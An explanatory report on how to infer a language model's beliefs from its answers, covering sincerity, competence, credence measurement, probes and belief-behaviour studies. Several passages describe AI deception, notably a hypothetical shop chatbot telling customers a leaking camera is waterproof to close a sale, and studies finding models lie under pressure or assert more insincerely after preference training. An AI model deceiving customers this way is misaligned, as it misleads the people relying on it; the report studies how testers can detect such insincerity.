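# Inferring an AI system's beliefs from its answers, and the evidence needed to trust them

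## How are a system's answer, its belief and the truth related?

An AI system's answer can be evidence of what the system believes and of what is true. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a mushroom is edible wants to know about the mushroom. Someone who tests the chatbot before its release may already know whether the mushroom is edible, and wants to find out whether the chatbot states what it believes. These two people need different evidence to reach their conclusions from the same answer.

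The inference to belief goes from "the system says p" to "it believes p", where p is any statement. The inference to truth goes from "it says p" to "p is true". People often infer truth by way of belief, assuming that the speaker says what it believes and that its belief is right. Temple Law School's *Hearsay* (2015) explains this route using a triangle that the legal scholar Laurence Tribe drew for hearsay (a statement that somebody made outside court and that a witness repeats inside it). One side is the step from belief to words, which can fail through ambiguity or insincerity. Another is the step from fact to belief, which can fail through faulty perception or memory, as when an honest witness stood too far away to see.

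People can also infer what is true from a system's answer without inferring what the system believes. For example, people rely on a thermometer to tell the temperature, even though it has no beliefs, because its past readings have been accurate.

### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as roughly the attitude of taking something to be the case, for instance that a coffee mug is on the desk. In this philosophical sense, the word implies less than it does in ordinary speech, because a belief requires neither reflection nor doubt. Beliefs also help to explain action. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief* (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science), give the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. But beliefs are only loosely tied to behaviour. For example, a Muscovite in 1937 could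 believe that Stalin's purges were wrong without showing it.

Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs, so this report uses a working definition. A belief is a state that the system treats as true and that shapes its answers and decisions across many contexts. This definition does not require the system to be conscious. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs, uses the capital of France as an example. A model that believes the capital is Paris will name Paris when asked, and will also give directions to Paris when somebody in the south of France wants to drive to the capital.

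A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. In an example from Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference work, a person who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of rain has a credence of 0.8 that it will rain.

An assertion is a statement that presents its content as true. "There is beer in the fridge" is normally an assertion, and "Put a beer in the fridge!" is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* adds a less obvious example. Somebody who says that if it is raining there will be umbrella salesmen in the street has asserted the whole conditional, but has not asserted that it is raining. For the same reason, a villain's speech that a chatbot writes for a play is no evidence of what the chatbot believes. (Whether a chatbot can assert anything in the full sense is itself a matter of dispute.)

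Testimony is a statement that a listener takes as a reason to believe its content. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, testimony happens whenever one person tells another something, so the term isn't limited to courtrooms. For example, a friend says that he has a new puppy, and his listener comes to believe that he has one.

A speaker is sincere when it says what it believes, and competent on a subject when its beliefs about that subject are usually true. A friend who praises a restaurant because her cousin owns it is insincere if she thinks the food is bad. If she praises it because she likes everything she eats, she is sincere but not a competent judge. A speaker's reliability is the share of its statements, of a given kind and in given conditions, that are true. It can differ from one subject to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's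 *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that people are very good at speaking truly about the music they like, but some of them are much worse on politics.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program fitted to a very large body of text. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes how it works. The program splits the text it receives into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then adjusts each list, using information from the tokens before it. From the last list, the program computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "Mike Trout plays for the", it might give a high probability to "Angels", a baseball team. The program then selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

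These probabilities are about how the text continues, not credences about baseball. "Angels" may be likely because the model has stored a fact about Trout, because the phrase is common, or because the preceding paragraph comes from a short story in which he plays for them. Chance also affects the answer, because many systems draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. A model that gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1 will output "no" about once in ten tries, even though nothing in the model has changed.

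Developers then train the model further towards answers that people prefer. They commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. People may prefer answers that the model does not represent as true. In the experiments reported in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), this training made models' answers less sincere, because the models asserted claims substantially more often, especially claims in which their measured internal belief was low.

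The prompt can also separate a system's answer from its belief. It contains the user's question and often instructions from the company that runs the service, which the user may never see. Those instructions can call for a sales pitch or a fictional character. Ren and colleagues wrote prompts that gave models a reason to state a falsehood, and found that many models contradicted their own answers to neutral questions on the same point. Neutral wording does not fully solve this. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a model can base its response on everything in the prompt and everything missing from it, so no phrasing can bypass the prompt's influence and reveal what the model "really thinks". They add that a model asked about its own beliefs may not consult any record of them, since it only has to produce a reasonable reply of the kind its training favoured.

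Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The same process produces the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning can change the answer, so a model may answer the same question differently with and without it. It is then unclear which answer shows the model's belief, or whether the model had a settled belief before it began. The written reasoning may also omit a factor that decided the answer, and users cannot always check because some developers censor or withhold the reasoning.

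### Four combinations of sincerity and belief

Suppose an online shop's chatbot tells a customer that a camera is waterproof. Four quite different situations can lie behind that one sentence:

- The chatbot believes that the camera is waterproof, and it is. The statement is sincere and right.
- The chatbot believes that the camera is waterproof because it has an outdated product page, and the current version leaks. The statement is sincere and wrong.
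- The chatbot correctly believes that the camera leaks, but its instructions push it to close the sale. The statement is insincere, the belief behind it is true, and the customer hears a falsehood.
- The chatbot wrongly believes that the camera leaks, and the same instructions push it to say the opposite. The statement is insincere, the belief is false, and the customer hears the truth by accident.

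On the traditional definition of lying, a statement that happens to be true can still be a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner in the Spanish Civil War believes that a comrade is hiding with his cousins. To mislead his interrogators, the prisoner tells them that the man is in the cemetery. The comrade is in fact there, and the guards arrest him. The prisoner lied under this definition because he stated what he believed to be false and meant his hearers to accept it. By the same definition, a speaker who sincerely reports that weapons exist has not lied, even if there are none.

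Ren and colleagues apply this distinction to language models. They say a model lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the receiver to accept the statement. A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the facts, and either lying or inaccuracy can occur without the other.

The four combinations leave out speakers who have no belief on the matter. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg describes a man named Fred, who invents a story that Barney has been at a conference all day. Barney was there, but Fred had no idea. His story was true by chance, and it did not contradict anything he believed. A language model can be in the same position when it fluently answers a question on which it has no stable view. Ren and colleagues put a model in a separate "no belief" category when its replies to neutral questions are inconsistent or show no knowledge, and they do not count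 its statement as a lie.

### The arithmetic of the two links

For a yes-or-no question, we can work out how often a speaker's statements are true from two numbers, the chance that the speaker does not deceive and the chance that the speaker is not mistaken. Laplace used these numbers for witnesses to a lottery draw in *De la probabilité des témoignages*, a chapter of his treatise on probability (third edition, 1820).

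Let *s* be the probability that a speaker is sincere and *c* the probability that it is competent, and suppose that an insincere speaker always states the opposite of its belief. With *s* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.95, the four combinations are as follows.

| Speaker | Belief | Statement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | True | True | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 |
| Sincere | False | False | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
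| Insincere | True | False | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 |
| Insincere | False | True | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 |

A statement is true if both links hold or if both fail. Reliability, *q*, is therefore

*q* = *sc* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*) = 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86.

A speaker that is sincere 90 per cent of the time and whose beliefs are right 95 per cent of the time tells the truth 86 per cent of the time. Only half a percentage point of that comes from accidental truths, when an insincere speaker with a false belief happens to give the right answer. Accidental truths are rarer when a question has more than two possible answers, because such a speaker can also pick another wrong answer. If it chooses evenly among the *n* − 1 answers it does not believe, Laplace's formula divides the accidental term by *n* − 1. With four possible answers, the speaker tells the truth about 85.7 per cent of the time.

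The multiplication also assumes that sincerity and competence are independent, meaning that the speaker is equally likely to be insincere whether its belief is true or false. This is doubtful for real systems. *Machine Bullshit* reports that training on human preferences increased deception more where the model had no information about a product's feature than where it had information that the feature was missing. If insincerity goes along with ignorance, average sincerity and competence are not enough to determine reliability. With sincerity at 0.9 and competence at 0.95, reliability is 0.95 if every false belief coincides with an insincere statement, and 0.85 if none does.

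A listener's credence in a "yes" should equal 0.86, the chance that the speaker answers truly, only if "yes" and "no" were also equally likely to begin with. Laplace imagined an urn with one white ball and many black ones. Someone draws a ball, and a witness calls it white. With 99 black balls and a witness who is right 86 per cent of the time, the probability that the ball was white is about 6 per cent, because black balls are drawn so often that mistaken or dishonest reports of white far outnumber correct ones.

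### Why 86 per cent does not identify the weak link

Someone who checks a large number of answers against the facts will learn *q*, and *q* alone does not settle *s* and *c*. The formula treats the two in exactly the same way, so swapping them changes nothing: sincerity of 0.95 with competence of 0.9 also gives 0.86. So do many other pairs, because the equation can be written as

2*q* − 1 = (2*s* − 1)(2*c* − 1),

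and a single product has many possible factors. Here are four speakers with the same record.

| Sincerity | Competence | Reliability | False statements due to honest error | False statements due to insincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 68% | 32% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0% | 100% |

The equation also has solutions at the other extreme. A speaker with sincerity of 0.1 and competence of 0.05 nearly always believes the wrong thing and nearly always says the opposite of what it believes, so it also scores 0.86. Such a speaker is unlikely, but the score does not rule it out.

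The difference may not matter to a customer who keeps asking the same kind of question about cameras in the same conditions, but it matters once either changes. If all four speakers in the table had perfect knowledge, the one with sincerity of 1.00 would become completely reliable, while the one with sincerity of 0.86 would not improve. If all four were perfectly sincere instead, the second would become completely reliable and the first would not improve. Better knowledge makes a speaker that is insincere more than half the time less reliable, because fewer of its insincere answers are true by accident.

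There is some evidence that the two links vary separately in AI models. Ren and colleagues compared 27 models by the amount of computation used to train them. Accuracy, measured with neutral questions, rose strongly with computation (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match perfectly), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and Ren and colleagues attribute differences in honesty largely to design and later training, so the negative correlation does not establish that more computation makes models less honest. Within this group, though, a higher accuracy score was not a sign of greater honesty. To tell accuracy from honesty, a tester needs to measure what the system believes as well as compare its statements with the facts. Ren and colleagues complain that developers have often skipped this measurement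 and presented tests of accuracy as tests of honesty.

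## When does an answer count as evidence of a belief?

To find out what a system believes, a tester can observe its answers, its other behaviour and, for some models, the numbers inside the network. Philosophers disagree about which of these matter. Interpretationists ask whether beliefs and desires explain the system's behaviour as a whole, while representationalists look for an internal state that functions as a belief. On either view, a single answer is only a small part of the evidence.

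### Explaining behaviour by belief and desire

According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationists hold that a creature has beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes sense as rational given them. For instance, a person's friends can use her beliefs and desires to predict that she will walk to the fridge. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour can be predicted well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

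Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that this view allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and does not require consciousness. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who notes that language models plausibly have beliefs and desires if interpretationism is correct. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the view to a chatbot in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*

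Interpretationists differ over what evidence the interpreter may use. As The Decoder explains in an article on Chalmers, Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and can use only the speaker's behaviour and utterances. David Lewis gave his interpreter all the physical facts.

Davidson and Lewis also differ over where to start. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain that Davidson's interpreter begins by assuming that the subject's beliefs are largely true. This works best on obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. Lewis would also attribute to the subject the mistakes we would have made with the same evidence and training. Suppose a shop's chatbot has only an outdated product page, which wrongly lists a camera as waterproof. Lewis's principle supports attributing that false belief to the chatbot,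 because anyone who had read only that page would believe it too.

Without some assumption of this kind, the method would explain nothing, because any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences, as Wilder, who writes about the psychology of language models, points out. Suppose a chatbot names Paris as the capital of France but sends everyone who wants to visit the capital to Lyon. Perhaps it believes the capital is Lyon and enjoys giving wrong answers to geography questions, or it believes the capital is Paris and wants to keep tourists away. To choose between these explanations, an interpreter has to ask what a rational agent with the chatbot's information ought to believe. Wilder reports that strong models come close to this standard in simple decision tasks, where researchers can fit one underlying belief to many outputs.

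### Finding a state that does the work

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes representationalism as the view that a believer has an internal state that carries information and helps cause what the believer does. On this view, accurate predictions of a system's behavior are not enough to show that it has beliefs. A language agent, which is a program that uses a language model to plan and act, may keep a written memory. *AI Wellbeing* suggests that such an agent's best candidate for a belief is a sentence in that memory, for example one recording that a Valentine's Day party is on Friday.

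An ordinary language model has no such notebook. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) surveys several philosophical theories of representation and argues that language models satisfy key conditions of each. Herrmann and Levinstein think that sceptics who say a model only predicts the next word confuse the goal of training with the means by which a model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Whether a model does something similar is an open question. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for answering it, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

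*Accuracy.* The state should separate true statements from false ones on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, because beliefs should help explain why models perform well. A state that has the same value for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru" fails. But testers can use only settled facts, which excludes string theory and most of economics. On settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

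To count as a belief, an internal state should be coherent, which means it should be roughly consistent, survive rewording and extend to combinations of statements. A state that marks both "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" as true fails. Levinstein and Herrmann found this kind of failure when they retested other researchers' probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activations. The probes had been trained on statements without negations. When the test included negated statements, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Testers can check coherence even where they do not know the facts. For example, a state should not mark the number of stars in the Milky Way as both odd and even. But a state that tracks what most Westerners believe could also pass this check.

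*Uniformity* means that the state should represent truth in the same way across subjects. A state that represents truth about the sizes of numbers but not about the locations of cities fails this condition. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false can differ between affirmative and negative statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity in real models. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for the tester's convenience, since a model could track the truth piecemeal.

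The model should *use* the state when it produces its output. Suppose a probe can read the truth of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from a state, but switching that state from true to false changes none of the model's answers about rain. Then the state contains the information, but the model doesn't use it for those answers. If answers get systematically worse after such a switch, the model was probably using the state.

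The accuracy condition is the most debatable of the four, because beliefs can be false. A model trained on carefully selected falsehoods might have many beliefs and still fail the test. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this but prefer accuracy because it is much easier to test than whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its training. They expect testers to look for systematically false beliefs only after finding a method that works on true ones.

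### Why the same words fit opposite beliefs

Even a system that plainly has beliefs may not state them. Herrmann and Levinstein compare a model that aims to tell the truth with one that aims to deceive. More true beliefs would help both achieve their aims, but their answers would be quite different.

An AI system's answer depends on both its beliefs and its aims, so the answer alone doesn't show what the system believes. When a customer asks whether a camera is waterproof, the shop's chatbot may answer "yes" because it believes the camera is waterproof and aims to inform, or because it believes the camera leaks and aims to mislead.

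How much the "yes" reveals about a chatbot's belief depends on how likely the chatbot is to want to inform or to mislead. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 chatbots believe that the camera is waterproof, and that half of the believers and half of the disbelievers want to inform, while the rest want to mislead. Then 350 believers say "yes" sincerely, and 150 disbelievers say "yes" to mislead. Of these 500 chatbots, 70 per cent believe that the camera is waterproof, the same share as among all 1,000. The share is also 70 per cent among those that say "no".

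In general, let *b* be the probability that the system believes the statement before it answers, and *s* the probability that it is sincere, whatever it believes. After a "yes", the probability that it believes the statement is

*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)).

When *s* is one half, the two halves cancel, leaving only *b*. With *b* at 0.7, other values of *s* give these results.

| Sincerity | "Yes" from believers | "Yes" from disbelievers | Share of "yes" answers that match the belief |
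|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 630 | 30 | 95% |
| 0.7 | 490 | 90 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 350 | 150 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 140 | 240 | 37% |

If a speaker is sincere less than half the time, a "yes" to a yes-or-no question is evidence against the belief. If the speaker is sincere exactly half the time, the "yes" is not evidence either way. This is true only of questions with two answers. With four equally likely answers, an insincere speaker has three answers it doesn't believe to choose from, so an answer from a speaker who is sincere half the time still raises the probability of the matching belief from 25 to 50 per cent.

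A tester needs a situation in which the rival explanations of the chatbot's answer predict different behaviour. Asking again doesn't provide one if the chatbot's aim stays the same, and neither does asking "Do you really believe that?", because a chatbot that is misleading the tester will also say "yes" and can give reasons on request. Suppose instead that the chatbot also answers questions from the shop's repair desk and packs cameras for a diving trip. It gets a bonus for every camera that comes back working, but using a protective case reduces the bonus.

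| Belief and aim | Tells a customer | Tells the repair desk | Packs a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterproof, informs everyone | Waterproof | Waterproof | No |
| Leaks, misleads everyone | Waterproof | Waterproof | Yes |
| Leaks, misleads only customers | Waterproof | Leaks | Yes |
| Waterproof, misleads only the repair desk | Waterproof | Leaks | No |

If a chatbot tells customers that a camera is waterproof but tells the repair desk that it leaks, it has misled somebody, but the tester still doesn't know which answer it believes. It can help to vary what the chatbot gains from each answer. Suppose it says "waterproof" when it earns a commission and "leaks" when it doesn't, although its information is the same. The commission has probably changed its aim, so the answer it gives without the commission is the better guide to its belief. This test works only if the tester knows what the chatbot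 gains from lying, and it would miss a chatbot that misleads everyone for no gain.

Whether the chatbot packs a case is better evidence, because it has the same reason to protect the bonus whatever it wants customers to think. Suppose a chatbot packs a case 90 per cent of the time if it believes the camera leaks, and 10 per cent of the time if it believes the camera is waterproof. If the two beliefs were equally likely beforehand, a chatbot that packs a case is 90 per cent likely to believe the camera leaks. The tester can work this out without estimating the chatbot's sincerity.

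This reasoning assumes that the chatbot cares about the bonus. Economists can elicit people's credences with payments that reward accurate reports. Under the Brier score, for example, someone who reports a credence of *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the statement is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. A person whose credence is 0.7 can expect 79 cents for reporting 0.7, 75 cents for reporting 0.5 and 70 cents for claiming certainty. Herrmann and Levinstein object that a language model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. An inaccurate answer must therefore hinder something the system already pursues, such as finishing its task. Language agents, which plan and act, give a tester more choices with such consequences to observe than a model that only produces text. A sceptic can still explain every choice by inventing a stranger aim, as Wilder's point about bizarre preferences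 implies, but each invention makes the explanation less plausible.

### From answers to degrees of confidence

Researchers often report how confident a model is that p, not only that it believes p. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examine this practice and defend three claims.

Their semantic claim is that scientists who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. These scientists attribute confidence about films and physics as well as about which word comes next, so they are not just describing next-word probabilities. They also want more than useful numbers. Many of them say they want to train honest models, and they recognise that a model could give well-judged probabilities by imitating a person who does.

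The metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, or degrees of belief, but the evidence is inconclusive. A model can move around a simulated environment through text commands and then describe it. Credences about the environment would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, which shows that the activations contain relevant information. Keeling and Street argue that probes could also do this if the model had desires that happened to correlate with truth.

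Keeling and Street's most damaging claim in practice is the epistemic one, that even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may not work. They consider three of these methods.

The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it, for example, how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The reply is partly random, so a model that answers "75 per cent" could have given a different figure.

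Asking a hundred times deals with that problem. If the model names Fincher 95 times, researchers may infer a credence of about 95 per cent. But the frequencies depend on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. The model gives each possible token *k* a score *x*ₖ and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ/*T*) / Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature. If "yes" and "no" are the only options and "yes" has a probability of 75 per cent at a temperature of 1, it has 90 per cent at 0.5 and about 63 per cent at 2. The model's stored knowledge is the same in all three cases. Rules that restrict sampling to the most probable tokens distort the frequencies in a similar way.

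Researchers can also read the probabilities directly, but they need a rule for turning probabilities of words into credences about films. Suppose a model is asked "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and gives "Yes" 60 per cent, "yes" and "sure" 5 per cent each, "No" 10 per cent, "probably" 12 per cent and irrelevant words the remaining 8 per cent. Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 0.60, but arbitrarily ignores its synonyms. Adding the synonyms gives 0.70, but the affirmative and negative answers then add up to only 0.80 instead of 1. Dividing by that total gives 0.875, but discards "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the question. There is no obvious way to combine a 12 per cent chance of saying "probably" with a 70 per cent chance of saying "yes". Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can also change all the numbers.

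Keeling and Street conclude that attributions of credence based on these methods may be generally false, even if models have credences. They consider the reply that a researcher can sample from all the tokens at the temperature used in training, usually 1. They accept that this removes the distortion, but see no positive reason yet to think that the remaining frequencies measure credence. A researcher could also combine results from many wordings, but Keeling and Street say that this too would need its own justification.

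Their argument counts more against exact figures than against rough attributions of belief. Temperature changes how much more probable the top token is than the others, but never which token is on top. Herrmann and Levinstein add that human beliefs are also imperfectly coherent, yet people still find it useful to attribute them. A user who only wants to know how often a model is right doesn't need credences. If 80 per cent of the statements to which the model assigns a probability of 80 per cent are true, the probabilities are useful whether or not they are credences.

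### If the model only plays a character

Some philosophers think that a chatbot never sincerely asserts anything, whether it is answering a question or writing a villain's speech for a play. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that people who talk to chatbots are engaged in make-believe, and that the outputs have no literal meaning, only meaning within the fiction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, also deny that the outputs have literal meaning, arguing that models lack the necessary intentions.

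According to Lederman and Mahowald, a model's text may get its meaning from the human text it is based on, as a photocopy does, without the model intending anything. They find this account harder to defend when a model introduces a new name for a new thing, because no human text used the name that way. If the model had beliefs and intentions, that would explain such cases, but Lederman and Mahowald do not claim to have shown that models have them.

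Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a ship's captain in 1850, and the captain says that nobody has ever flown across the Atlantic. An interpreter can use the captain's beliefs to predict the conversation, even though the model need not share them. For example, if the user asks for the quickest way to New York, the captain will recommend a ship. The interpreter can reason about the captain as Sydney's friends reason about her, but the predictions fail once the user ends the game.

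A state that shapes the model's answers across different characters is a better candidate for a belief of the model itself. For instance, to play the captain convincingly, the model has to avoid mentioning inventions later than 1850, which requires information that the captain lacks. The polite assistant that normally answers may be a character too, so its manner proves nothing either way. Wilder leaves open whether there is an agent with beliefs behind the characters or only a platform that simulates several agents.

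The character-playing view gives less reason to doubt that an answer is true than to doubt that the chatbot believes it. Mallory himself thinks it may sometimes be more rational to trust a chatbot's output than a person's.

### Moore's paradox and a speaker called Robin

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence may well be true, since it often rains without the speaker knowing. But asserting it is absurd, because a person who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it.

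Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models recognise the absurdity of asserting something and then denying that you believe it. Eleven were models whose weights anyone can download, from the Qwen, K2-Horizon and Gemma families, and the twelfth was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely said one of 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", followed by "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". They then asked whether what she said made sense.

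Overall, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than the ordinary ones and more often than the contradictions, as people do. Rewording Moore's sentences generally did not raise acceptance, but changing the story so that Robin was not asserting anything did. When she read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and added that she did not believe it, acceptance rose on average by 53 percentage points for models that reasoned in writing first and by 40 for models that did not. The same change raised acceptance of the ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. The models therefore distinguished asserting a sentence from reciting it, at least in a story about someone else.

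To find the source of these judgements, Zheng and colleagues then asked the models what Robin would say in various situations. In one, her evidence shows that a glass walkway is safe, but the walkway frightens her and she believes it isn't safe. Most models had her say what she believed, against her evidence, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that". Yet when the researchers gave the models that sentence and asked what situation Robin might be in, many accepted the same situation for which they had ruled it out. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the rate of such mismatches ranged from 27 to 58 per cent across the model families.

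The written reasoning suggests that the models were recalling a rule. When the prompt gave no background, the models rejected the sentence in 70 per cent of the reasoning texts by naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. None of the texts contained an argument from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. Zheng and colleagues caution that such texts may not reflect the computation behind an answer.

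The models judged whether Robin's sentence made sense, and the prompt specified that she was sincere, so the experiment did not measure whether the models' own assertions were sincere. A chatbot could answer every question correctly and still tell a customer that a leaking camera is waterproof. It would have no reason to add "but I don't believe that", because a liar also wants to appear to believe what it says. Lying works because listeners expect speakers to believe their own assertions, so learning this rule is as useful for deceiving people as for being honest with them.

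## Do stated beliefs predict what a system goes on to do?

If a system's stated beliefs guide its decisions, an observer should be able to predict those decisions from the beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models. Stated probabilities predicted capable models' decisions well and weaker models' decisions much less well. Other researchers have found models that bet against their own forecasts, or make diagnoses that their stated probabilities don't fully account for. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the models, the tasks and what counts as a match between stated beliefs and decisions.

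### One hidden number for each case

In one of Smolin and Wilder's cases, a 70-year-old man reports neither diabetes nor high blood pressure, and the language model must judge whether he has chronic kidney disease. It can state a probability, recommend for or against screening him, or advise on a bet that he has the disease. If the model has a belief about this man, all these answers should reflect the same degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder call it *z*, a number between 0 and 1. Nobody can observe *z* directly, so they estimate it from the answers.

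They assume that each case has a single *z* and that, given *z*, the answers are independent of one another. Any link between the probability that the model states for this man and the decision it makes about him must therefore run through *z*. For a decision with two options, they use the formula

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β logit(*z*), with β > 0.

Here *a* = 1 means taking the action that makes sense if the man has the disease, such as screening him. The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. The number α reflects how readily the model takes the action, and β reflects how sharply its choice depends on *z*. Each type of decision has its own α and β, which are the same for every patient. Smolin and Wilder also assume that the probabilities the model states scatter around *z* itself, which lets them read *z* as a probability.

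Without such restrictions, a single number could reproduce any behaviour. The first decimal place of *z* could encode whether the model recommends screening, the second whether it accepts the bet, and so on, even if those answers contradicted each other. Requiring β to be positive prevents this, because a higher *z* can then only make screening and betting more likely. A model that screened the patients it called healthy and sent home the ones it called ill would fit badly. As Wilder points out, a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, so *z* has to affect the predicted behaviour in the way a belief would.

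Smolin and Wilder also tried looser versions, with two hidden numbers per case or a more flexible relationship between *z* and the answers. Neither predicted noticeably better, so one number was enough for these tasks.

### Sixteen questions about each case

The kidney patients came from a US national health survey. A second set of cases came from transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. The model had to judge whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third set, the model read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions had produced the higher average result.

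Each set had 500 cases, and the researchers asked the model 16 questions about each case. The model had to give a numerical probability for one question, a rating on a five-step scale for two, and a decision for the other 13. One of the decision questions, such as whether to screen the patient, didn't specify the stakes. The other 12 did, as a probability above which the model should act, as how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, or as a bet.

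The weakest models included the small Gemma 3 4B, and the strongest included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For each model, Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β on some of the cases. On new cases, they then inferred *z* from the answers to the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, or inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the answers.

The predictions were scored by concordance. When a model screened one patient and not another, the prediction was concordant if it gave the screened patient the higher chance of screening. Guessing would get half of these pairs right and score 0.5. The highly capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in those models' answers. The less capable models scored much lower.

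For the most capable models, the method also worked on kinds of questions it had not been fitted to. Smolin and Wilder could fit it to thresholds and costs and then predict bets, or fit it to two of the three subjects and predict decisions in the third. Accuracy fell much more for weaker models, whose responses depended more on the setting.

A user is unlikely to ask 16 questions, so it matters how well a single answer predicts behaviour. In the best models, one stated probability achieved over 90 per cent of the improvement over guessing that all the other answers achieved together. For example, guessing gives a concordance of 0.50. If all the other answers gave 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the improvements would be 0.40 and 0.37, and the stated probability would achieve about 93 per cent of the improvement.

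A number a model reports can predict its decisions without being a good guide to the truth. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that the confidence models report reflects how committed they are to an answer more than whether it is right. A good prediction also does not explain the decision. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found that models had only limited ability to say which features of a case drove their choices. A model's "60 per cent" for the kidney patient may therefore predict its decision to screen him, even if its account of why it chose screening is wrong.

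### A stated 60 per cent and a refused bet

Smolin and Wilder discuss a model that gives an event a probability of 60 per cent but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds. The bet gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. At 60 per cent, its expected value is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points.

Refusing a bet gains nothing, so a bettor who wants the most points on average should accept any bet with a positive expected gain. A bet that gains *r* points or loses one meets this condition when *zr* > 1 − *z*, or equivalently *z* > 1/(*r* + 1), where *z* is the bettor's probability of winning. With *r* = 2 the threshold is one third, so a bettor who is 60 per cent confident should accept.

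The model might have refused because it never believed its own figure, or because it has a higher threshold for betting. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, the model's actual threshold is the value of *z* at which it accepts half the time, and the logit of that threshold is −α/β. The table compares two invented models, both with β = 4. One has the threshold that the bet implies, and the other has a threshold of 0.7.

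| Degree of belief | Accepts, with a threshold of 1/3 | Accepts, with a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 76% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 99% | 15% |
| 0.8 | over 99% | 90% |

The cautious model usually refuses the bet when it is 60 per cent confident and usually accepts it at 80 per cent. Its choices differ from those the payoffs in the prompt favour, but they still follow its degree of belief, and an observer who has seen its earlier bets can predict the next one.

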